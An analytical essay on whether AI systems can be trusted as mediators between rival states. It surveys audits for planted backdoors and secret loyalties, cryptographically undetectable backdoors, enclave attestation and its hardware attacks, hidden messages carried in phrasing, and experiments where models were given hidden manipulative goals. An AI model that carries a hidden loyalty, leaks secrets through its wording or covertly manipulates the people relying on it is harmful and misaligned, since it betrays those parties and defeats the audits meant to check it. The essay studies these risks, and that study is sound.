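A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker knows, called the trigger. The maker can add it by poisoning the training data, which means mixing examples of the hidden behaviour in with ordinary ones, or by editing the model's weights directly. A mediator with a backdoor might be fair on every subject except one river valley. A secret loyalty is a broader version, in which the model favours a particular leader or country whenever a suitable occasion arises and otherwise behaves normally.

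Researchers test auditors by planting such behaviour in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what had been planted, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or adjust the model's internal activity did less well, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%. Access to the weights contributed little in this test, although it is supposed to be the great advantage of checking a machine rather than a person.

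The investigator knew there was something to find, which a government would not. But it was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably do better. Results also varied widely with how the researchers had trained the model being tested. When they had planted a behaviour by training the model on documents that described it, the best tool found it in more than 80% of runs. When they had used examples of the behaviour itself and trained the model harder not to confess, the tools gave almost no benefit. Anyone who wanted to tamper with a real mediator could read these results and choose the training that is harder to detect.

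Loyalty to one politician was even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried five fixed sets of questions and prompts on models with such a loyalty. None revealed it when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. Once the auditors knew the name, no test succeeded more than 17% of the time, or more than 3% for models in which poisoned examples made up an eighth of the training data or less. Rival states are better placed than most auditors, because each has an obvious suspect. Auditors can also repeat a test on a copy of the model as often as they like, which makes even a 17% success rate per attempt useful.

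Automatic scanners do better on simpler backdoors. A Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In the poisoned models, the trigger always produced the same output. When the hidden behaviour varied, as in models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. A slanted border proposal would also vary with the case, so it is more like the insecure code than the fixed output.

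*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on models including one that misbehaved when a prompt began with a certain deployment marker. The method listed phrases about being deployed, but none of them triggered the backdoor. An inspector would have a lead but no proof, much like Crypto AG's more suspicious customers.

All these auditors were looking for behaviour that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success at this may not carry over to finding tendencies that arise on their own in training. An audit that finds nothing is therefore better evidence against sabotage than against unintended goals.

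How much should a clean audit reassure a government? Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has tampered with the model, and that the system could betray it in no other way. It starts with p, the probability of faithful performance, at 0.7. In the earlier example of a negotiation where betrayal would cost a great deal, the trust threshold was 0.8. If an audit catches tampering 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lifts p to

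0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.42) ≈ 0.85,

which is enough. If the audit catches tampering only 17% of the time, a clean result lifts p to about 0.74, and the government should still refuse. Unfortunately, a competent saboteur would run the published audits first and keep only a backdoor that passed them. Against that saboteur, a clean result from the same audits is worth nothing.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

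In principle, how well a maker can hide a backdoor depends on what the inspector can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains two results by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. A maker can hide a backdoor in any kind of model if the inspector can only query it. Hiding one from an inspector who also has the weights and the training data is harder, and the proof that it can be done covers only particular, simple networks.

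*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to deeper networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers. An honest maker draws the table at random, but a dishonest one can draw it together with a secret pattern, so that any input produces nearly the same output with the pattern added as without it. The two kinds of table are so alike statistically that no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power the inspector has. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody without the secret can find such pairs of inputs in a reasonable time. In a mediator, the equivalent would be two very different texts that the system treats as nearly the same and that only its maker can produce.

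The proof doesn't cover the networks behind today's language models, which have no such first layer. It also suggests a defence, because the trick depends on who draws the random numbers. If both rivals contributed to the draw, neither could slip in a pattern of its own. But they would have to make the model together instead of choosing an existing one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more comforting result for backdoors planted through poisoned data. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and an equal number of examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when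 the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The defender needs examples of the backdoor in action, which a government doesn't have if its mediator has never visibly misbehaved. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights.

Rivals may learn more from how a developer made a model than from the finished model. When Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of the training data, it picked out poisoned examples even when they were rare, though it was less precise in those cases. A developer that opened its training data and records to both governments would give them better evidence than the weights alone. Few companies would want to do this, and the governments would still need proof that the records belonged to the model they were inspecting.

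### What attestation proves

Suppose both sides have examined a model and accepted it. They now need to know that the same model is running at the talks. The usual tool is a secure enclave, like the one in the proposal for AI laboratories. Besides keeping its contents private, it provides attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running on a particular machine. Roughly, this works as follows:

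1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. When the model loads, the enclave calculates a hash of the weights and software. A hash is a short string that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one number.
3. A government sends the enclave a fresh random number.
4. The enclave signs the hash and the random number together and sends back the result.
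5. The government checks the signature against the manufacturer's published information, and compares the hash with that of the model it examined.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old, genuine answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on recent Nvidia hardware, the protection also covers the graphics chips that run large models and the links between them. This prevents the data centre's system software from reading what the parties submit or what the model replies, even while the chips are processing it.

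*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A rigged model has a hash like any other model, so if both governments had accepted it without noticing the backdoor, it would pass attestation every morning with the backdoor still in place.

The protection also covers only what is inside the enclave. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, note that an AI agent's document stores, outside tools and links to other agents may be outside the enclave even when the model is inside. If a mediator fetches a map from an outside server, it will use whatever map the server sends, and its attestation will still be valid even if the map is wrong.

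### The chip and whoever houses it

*AMD SEV-SNP* lists AMD itself first among the things users have to trust. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so in talks between Washington and Beijing, China would be relying on an American manufacturer to confirm that the mediator was the one both sides had agreed to use. China never bought from Crypto AG and would have similar reasons to refuse American processors. A Chinese processor would give Washington the same problem.

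Users also have to trust whoever has physical control of the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a computer's memory and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the way current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled pattern, so an attacker can work out secrets from the patterns, and fixing this requires a change to the processor itself. These attacks require physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers good protection against strangers, but not against a rival that houses the mediator and controls the guards.

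An attacker who steals the key used to sign attestations can sign a hash of the agreed model while running a different one, and the other side will see a valid signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation key on one generation of AMD processors. It adds that TEE.fail had extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on.

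Manufacturers have fixed some of these weaknesses, and an attack on one generation of processor may fail on the next. A hospital or bank might reasonably decide that this is secure enough. It is much harder to protect the machine from two intelligence services, one of which may have it in its own building for years.

### Models as trusted third parties

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes using a model as the intermediary when two parties can't find one they both trust. It begins with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers solved this long ago with methods that compute an answer from encrypted numbers. But those methods need a precisely defined calculation, and there isn't one for a question like "is this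 draft treaty compatible with our security?" A language model can read both sides' documents and answer. The parties agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what they may submit and what it may reply.

The proposal requires that the model keep nothing from one session to the next, that the parties fix, and be able to verify, where information can flow, and that the model be both capable and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, while the company wants to protect its business secrets. The model reads the company's code and database and may answer only YES or NO. The regulator never sees the code, and a one-word answer can reveal very little of it.

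A mediator would have to write more than one word, and each extra sentence could leak a secret. The proposal also assumes that someone has already vetted the model and found no known backdoors, which is the hardest step for auditors. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions are only partly achievable so far, and that their guarantees are weaker than the mathematical proofs behind ordinary cryptography.

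In September 2026 Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, reported a working version. They used enclaves because the purely cryptographic alternative is so slow: one such system takes about five minutes to produce each fragment of a word from a 7-billion-parameter model. They ran three models of about that size on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip, and gave them three jobs:

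- answering other parties' questions about one party's private document
- finding what several parties' private collections have in common
- answering questions from a private database

An enclave does not stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer. Duddu and He designed queries to extract protected details, and these succeeded against the unprotected models between 49% and 100% of the time. They then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals protected details. With these defenses, leaks fell to 5% or less in every test. The models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, but checking an answer took about nine seconds, and rewriting one took nearly half a minute more.

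For a government, 5% is still a lot. If each hostile query had an independent 5% chance of extracting a secret, twenty queries would have a 64% chance of extracting at least one. At 1%, the figure would be 18%. Duddu and He point out that the true rates may be higher than the measured ones, because the tests counted only details that a separate program had marked as sensitive, such as names, places and dates. In a negotiation, the most important secret is usually how little a government would settle for, and a model can reveal that without mentioning a name or a date. Duddu and He also assume that Intel and Nvidia are honest, and they do not consider most attacks on the enclave itself.

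A machine in an enclave might also be able to forget on demand, which no human envoy can do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine that two countries send generals to tour each other's bases and see the secret weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, and then forget what they saw. Real generals can't forget on demand, so each country hides its best weapons, and the two may fight because they disagree about who would win. A program in an enclave can commit in advance to deleting what it has read, but that commitment is reliable only if the hardware prevents anyone from keeping a copy. The settlement also reveals information, because if the machine recommends a large concession, both governments can guess what it saw even after it has deleted the details.

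Governments might send their own AI delegates into the enclave, and the delegates would then have to judge whether it was safe to speak. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this in over 2,000 runs with ten models in the role of someone selling an invention. They used no real enclave and varied only what they told the models about it. A judge model scored how much each seller disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 without an enclave, 0.45 when the instructions only asserted that there was one, and 0.47 when an attestation check also passed. On average, an unsupported claim therefore increased disclosure almost as much as evidence did, and three of the ten models disclosed less after a successful check. After a failed check, the average fell to 0.09, and all ten models disclosed less than they had with the assertion alone.

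Bottazzi and Park had earlier tested the idea in the board game Diplomacy, in which players make secret pacts. AI players that could negotiate with guaranteed deletion formed fewer and weaker alliances than those without it. The reason isn't clear, but the result suggests that a secure setting alone doesn't make negotiators candid.

### How to measure a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. To confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

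Britain and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007, and later jointly developed an information barrier that used gamma rays to check for plutonium and for the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The pairing was unusual because Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway has promised never to acquire them, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn anything about weapon design. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain sending the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

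The host fears that the device will leak the warhead's design, and the inspector fears a false reading, such as a green light for a container with no warhead in it. Each would like to be the last to handle the device. The host may suspect that the inspector hid a transmitter in it while examining it, and the inspector may suspect that the host, after keeping it overnight, rigged it to show green for anything. Britain and Norway responded by designing the device together and keeping it simple enough for both to understand. Inspectors can also pick at random from several identical devices, using one and taking another apart.

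With an AI mediator, each government is both host and inspector, because it has secrets in the machine and depends on the machine's conclusions about the other side. Joint design and random selection would still help, but an AI model is too complex to check the way engineers can check an information barrier, by following its calculation from the detector to the light. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a dedicated chip, kept inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Inspectors could X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, which might satisfy both sides that it was the agreed one. But the blueprints would consist largely of the model's weights, and inspectors would be no better at reading them in that form.

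Some designs keep the secret out of the device. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed comparing a container's contents with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host first loads the detectors with a hidden count, the inverse of what the genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons then pass through the object and add to the count. If the object matches, every detector ends up with the same total, and the inspector sees a blank. If it doesn't, the totals differ. The inspector decides at random which detectors go with which object, so the host can't prepare a set to suit a fake. The detectors can't leak the warhead's design because they never record it. An AI mediator can't be kept from the secrets in this way, because it has to read both sides' positions to find a compromise.

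### Hidden messages

A device can also leak information through outputs that look harmless. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed to know that the system's messages were genuine, and the United States needed to know that nobody could forge them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, showed that the proposed messages had room for a hidden channel, as he recounted twenty years later in *The History of Subliminal Channels*. A message could take more than one valid form, and the choice of form could carry extra information that no ordinary check would reveal. Ten hidden bits could identify one silo in 1,000, which is enough to give away a missile's location.

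Ordinary language can hide far more information than those messages could. If a mediator could phrase a sentence in 1,024 equally good ways, its choice could carry ten hidden bits, and a single page would be enough to pass on one side's minimum terms. The other government's experts would find nothing wrong with the page. Someone would have to rig the system to do this, and restricting its replies to a few fixed forms would remove most of its capacity to send hidden information.

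Timing can leak information too, even when the system works as described. A long answer takes longer to produce, so an observer outside the enclave can estimate its length and infer something about the secrets used to produce it. To hide the length, Duddu and He made the model produce the same amount of text every time and discarded the padding.

### Rehearsing against a copy

A government that has a copy of the mediator to check can also use it to practise. It can present its case in thousands of ways, see which version gets the best terms, and use that one in the talks. Governments also prepare for human mediators, sometimes with a colleague playing the part, but the colleague can only imitate the mediator and gets tired. An exact copy responds as the real mediator will, and the government can reset it after every attempt.

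Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in practice requires public model weights, since the parties need something to compare the hash with. But public weights also let an adversary take their time preparing inputs that mislead the model, without anyone noticing. Keeping the weights secret would prevent this but also rule out most of the checking. Supervised sessions with a limited number of questions would reduce both the opportunity for attack and the amount of checking the parties could do.

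One reply is that both sides can rehearse, so neither gains. This seems partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that a mediator would on average award each side half of a disputed territory, and that the wording of one side's case shifts the award by a couple of percentage points either way (a standard deviation of 2, on a bell curve). A government that tries 1,000 wordings on a copy of the mediator can expect its best one to gain about 6.5 points. If its rival does the same, the two gains roughly cancel. A rival with the computing power to try a million wordings can expect to gain about 9.7 points, so trying a thousand times as many wordings adds only about 3 points of territory.

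The calculation assumes that better wording brings steady, modest gains. It doesn't account for a rare fault that makes the system yield completely, which one side might find and the other miss. In that case the side with more computing power and better engineers has a much larger advantage, and its opponent may never learn why it lost.

The other reply is that once such a fault is found, developers can retrain the model and test whether the fault has gone, whereas a foreign ministry that discovers a human mediator's weakness for flattery can't remove it. If either side could exploit a fault, both have a reason to report it before the other uses it. But if it helps only one side, for instance because the system gives too much weight to a kind of historical claim that only one country can make, that country will probably keep quiet. Every repair also produces a new model with a new hash, so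 both governments have to start their inspection again.

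## What changes when one system mediates many disputes at once

Inspecting a model takes so much work that governments would want to reuse one that had already passed. A human mediator can handle only a few disputes at a time, but copies of one AI system could handle every dispute whose parties accepted it. All of those parties would then be exposed to the same faults.

### Twenty disputes and one fault

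Suppose 20 pairs of rivals are in mediation, and each pair faces a 5% chance that its mediator fails, for instance by misleading one side about what the other will accept. If 20 human mediators work independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20), and the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero (0.05^20).

Now suppose all 20 pairs use the same AI system, and the only danger is a 5% chance of a fault that ruins every mediation. There is a 95% chance that none fail and a 5% chance that all 20 do. The expected number of failures is still one, because 20 × 0.05 = 1.

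A government with a single dispute faces a 5% risk under either arrangement, so it has no reason to prefer one. Correlated failure, where one fault affects many cases at once because they rely on the same system, matters only if 20 failures together do more than 20 times the harm of one. This seems likely with wars, because peacekeepers and relief money are limited. If one ceasefire collapses, it can get help that would not be available to all 20 if they collapsed in the same month. Fighting can also spread across borders.

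The table shows the average harm if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so two failures are four times as bad as one. In the middle row, there is a 2.5% chance of a fault that ruins every mediation, and the rest of each mediator's 5% risk is independent.

| Source of the risk | At least one failure | All 20 fail | Expected failures | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent mediators | 64% | practically never | 1 | 1.95 |
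| Half shared, half independent | 42% | 2.5% | 1 | 10.7 |
| One shared fault | 5% | 5% | 1 | 20 |

Squaring is arbitrary, but any rule that makes each additional failure worse than the last would put the rows in the same order.

Much of the extra harm would fall on countries outside the dispute. Two governments choosing a mediator will consider their own 5% and have little reason to count how much their choice adds to the shared risk. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would.

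### How similar the failures would be

Copies of one model tend to be wrong together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions. Their errors were so closely correlated that the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the usual formula, 20 copies would still be equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

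Those copies were all answering the same questions, whereas 20 disputes would each pose different ones. A model's mistake about the course of one river harms only the dispute over that river. A habit that carries over from one dispute to another is more dangerous. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models gave way more often to speakers who claimed more authority. Two of them changed their answers in 2.0% and 3.5% of cases when the speaker was a medical student, but in 12.8% and 14.4% when it was a specialist. If a mediator had the same habit, a delegation could exploit it by sending every message in the name of its most senior general. Once one government discovered this, its allies could do the same in their own disputes.

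Using 20 different models would help less than it seems, because different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this is especially true of more accurate models, the ones governments would want.

But human mediators aren't fully independent either. Many of them learn from the same handbooks and answer to the same few governments, and a new US president can affect every dispute that has an American envoy. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree too much without first choosing what would count as independence. The table therefore rates human mediators too favorably in its top row and probably rates machines too harshly in its bottom row.

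Raghavan has since defended shared systems against some of their critics, who fear that more people would be shut out of work if every employer ranked job applicants with the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use. But the number of peace agreements isn't fixed. If 20 mediations fail, 20 other pairs of rivals don't make peace instead, so the reply doesn't carry over to mediation.

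Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of diverse judgment and tends to favour what is already familiar. This objection does apply to mediators. When one envoy's approach fails, a second sometimes tries something the first would not have considered, and another copy of the same model is less likely to do that. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that combining many algorithms into one could work at least as well as using them separately, but are unsure whether this is practical.

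### How soon someone notices

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single shared algorithm might make faults easier to detect and remove. The calculation above doesn't include this advantage because all 20 mediations in it happen at once.

If the mediations happen one after another and the developer repairs the fault after the first failure, the shared system has a 5% chance of failing, and would fail only once. Its expected number of failures is 0.05, compared with one for the human mediators, who can't pass on a correction so completely. If the fault ruins k mediations before it is repaired, the expected number is 0.05k. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the average harm is 0.05k². That is less than the human mediators' 1.95 if the developer repairs the fault by the sixth failure, and more if the repair comes later.

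The argument from scale depends heavily on how quickly people notice a fault. If the system mistakes a supply convoy for an attack, the accused side will complain within hours. A slight tilt in the wording of border clauses could go unnoticed for years, as the weakness in Crypto AG's machines did. Developers could rerun old cases on the repaired system to find which agreements the fault affected, which nobody can do with a human mediator. But the repair would not change a treaty the parties had already signed, and the side that gained from the fault would not want to renegotiate.

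Supporters of AI mediation also point to the record that a widely used system would build up. Algeria's famous success in 1981 is only one case, and we don't know how Algeria would have done in the next twenty. A system that had mediated 300 disputes without a known failure would offer much better evidence. That record would be good evidence against faults that show up everywhere, since even a few successful cases would make those unlikely. It would be much weaker evidence against a fault that appears only under unusual conditions, because those conditions may not have arisen in any of the 300 disputes. Someone who controlled the system could also let it mediate 299 minor disputes honestly, over matters like fishing and customs duties, and then use the trust this earned to cheat in an important one.

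The record would also have to be public, and most governments want to keep their negotiations secret. If they published only whether each dispute ended in agreement, outsiders would learn little about the system's honesty.

### What it learns from other disputes

A system that mediates many disputes could combine what it learns from them, if its developer lets it keep records or trains the next version on those disputes. It could compare each government's opening demands with the terms that government finally accepted. One negotiation is weak evidence of a government's habits, because so much depends on the circumstances. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an estimate from 25 comparable negotiations would be five times as precise as an estimate from one.

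Working on many disputes at once could make the system a better mediator, because it would have the independent information that Fey and Ramsay's shuttling mediator lacks. For example, a government's behavior in ten other disputes might show whether its threats were usually serious.

When one system mediates many disputes, governments can no longer protect themselves as well by telling each mediator only part of what they know. A government might disclose how much fuel it has in storage during a trade dispute, and how many troops it can keep in the field during a border dispute. Neither fact reveals much alone. A system with both facts could estimate how long the country could fight, and so could anyone with access to the system. Foreign ministries that act as mediators often keep files too, but an envoy doesn't usually know what the same government said in confidence in a dozen other negotiations.

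If governments expected the system to carry their secrets from one dispute to another, they would be as guarded in minor disputes as in their most dangerous ones, and the system would learn less from all of them. The developer could delete everything after each case, but then the system could not learn from experience. Keeping only general lessons might not protect anyone, because the UN has fewer than 200 member states. A lesson about landlocked countries with a nuclear-armed neighbour applies to so few of them that it would effectively identify them.

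### Persuading both sides

The right to refuse protects a party less if the mediator is very persuasive, and a widely used AI system could be just as persuasive with every delegation in every dispute it mediates.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. The experiment covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). It compared models of different sizes, eight ways of instructing them and three kinds of extra training. Persuasive power came mainly from the amount of factual information in the replies, and less from using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person.

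That experiment didn't settle whether AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no consistent difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave a clearer answer. It compared newer models with skilled, well-paid human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 15 minutes. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

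The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, when they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers.

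Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the advantage to speed. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

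There is also some evidence that the AI is more patient. Even at human speed, its conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. A language model doesn't get tired or annoyed the way an envoy does after making the same argument for the tenth time.

None of this shows how professional negotiators would respond. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers who had little at stake, and they point out that people might respond differently face to face or to someone they already know. Diplomats have instructions that no conversation can change, and advisers who can check claims. They also know far more about their subject than a survey participant does, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among more knowledgeable participants (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among less knowledgeable ones). An AI mediator would probably move an experienced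 negotiator less than the AI moved these participants, but even a small shift could matter if two governments were close to a deal.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading may not protect a government much, because its delegates need to stay persuaded only until they sign. A government would do better to insist that the mediator write short messages at a human pace, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment and would give government staff time to check its claims.

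In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested something closer to a rigged mediator. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a riskier investment. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For a second group, the researchers gave the model the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards slanted towards the same goal.

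On public policy, the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did both with and without manipulative instructions, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Both also did better than the cards on investments. On health supplements the results were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held. The manipulative version used at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Across the experiments, how often a model used the techniques did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people. Rivals who searched a mediator's transcripts for threats and flattery could therefore miss a model that was leading one side towards a bad deal.

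Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. The comparison pooled the different groups, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the participants. But the finding raises the possibility that a mediator could treat two delegations identically and still influence one more than the other.

Human mediators manipulate people too. Power mediators do it openly, and Carter had Sadat's intercepted messages. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters achieved nearly two-thirds of the AI's effect, so the AI was better at something good human persuaders can already do. But with AI, one company or government could use that ability in many disputes at once. A developer that gave its model a slight preference for a particular kind of settlement could spread it to all 20 agreements, whereas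 an envoy who pushes his own solution affects only one.

### Who can withdraw the mediator

A mediator's home government can usually recall the mediator, and a government could have the same power over a shared AI system. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, and describes the order as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI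 model.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and considered the problem minor. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The commerce secretary had already let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported.

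If 20 pairs of rivals had been using one of these models as their mediator, they would all have lost it on the same evening, for a reason unrelated to any of them. A list of trusted partners would also have let the US government decide which disputes got their mediator back first. At least everyone would have known what had happened, and parties who were still talking could have turned to a human. The loss would have been more serious if the system had been judging compliance with ceasefires, because either side could have moved its forces during nearly three weeks without a monitor.

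A state that recalls an envoy normally interrupts one negotiation. The envoy's deputies still know what the parties said, and another country can offer to take over. Governments also pressure envoys, as in the American instructions to threaten a blockade in St. Domingo, but an envoy can object, resign or tell the press. If a government ordered a company to change its model, the next update could affect every dispute the model was mediating. The company's employees might object, but the mediator would look the same to the negotiators unless they had a way to detect hidden changes.

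The American government has continued to influence which models companies release. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the late June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wider release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration calls its arrangements with developers voluntary and has not published them. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, that it is unknown whether the arrangements prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

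Each side in an AI-mediated dispute would want its own copy of the model to inspect. A copy would also protect a government from losing the mediator without warning. But Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to people using the model over the internet. The US government might therefore be able to stop a company from giving a rival a copy, even though having one would make the mediator easier to trust.

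China has similar worries and is acquiring similar powers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that they say allow American surveillance. China is also moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. MacCarthy argues that after June it will be hard to persuade other countries to depend entirely on American models that "might vanish overnight". For the same reason, a country might refuse an American AI mediator even in a dispute that doesn't involve the United States.

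## What experiments comparing AI and human mediators have found

A government may refuse an AI mediator because of the company or country behind it. If it accepts one, its negotiators still have to decide how much to tell the AI and how seriously to take its suggestions. Researchers have begun to test parts of this, mostly with students and online volunteers who argue over refunds or household chores. Some of the best-known results come from people who didn't know their mediator was an AI, so those results can measure the AI's skill but not people's trust in it as a machine.

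### Skill in a staged dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch simulated a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund for what they think is the wrong jersey, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, a language model, played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. The sellers earned $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal, with no bonus if either side walked away. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human novice recruited from the same website as the sellers, and 59 had no mediator.

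The mediators followed the dispute message by message and could step in after each one. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. It tended to propose a complete settlement, such as a full refund after the buyer returned the jersey at his own expense, with both sides rewriting their reviews. The human mediators were more likely to say that everyone would have to compromise. Some of this gap may reflect effort and typing speed, since novices working for a few dollars had little reason to draft a detailed settlement.

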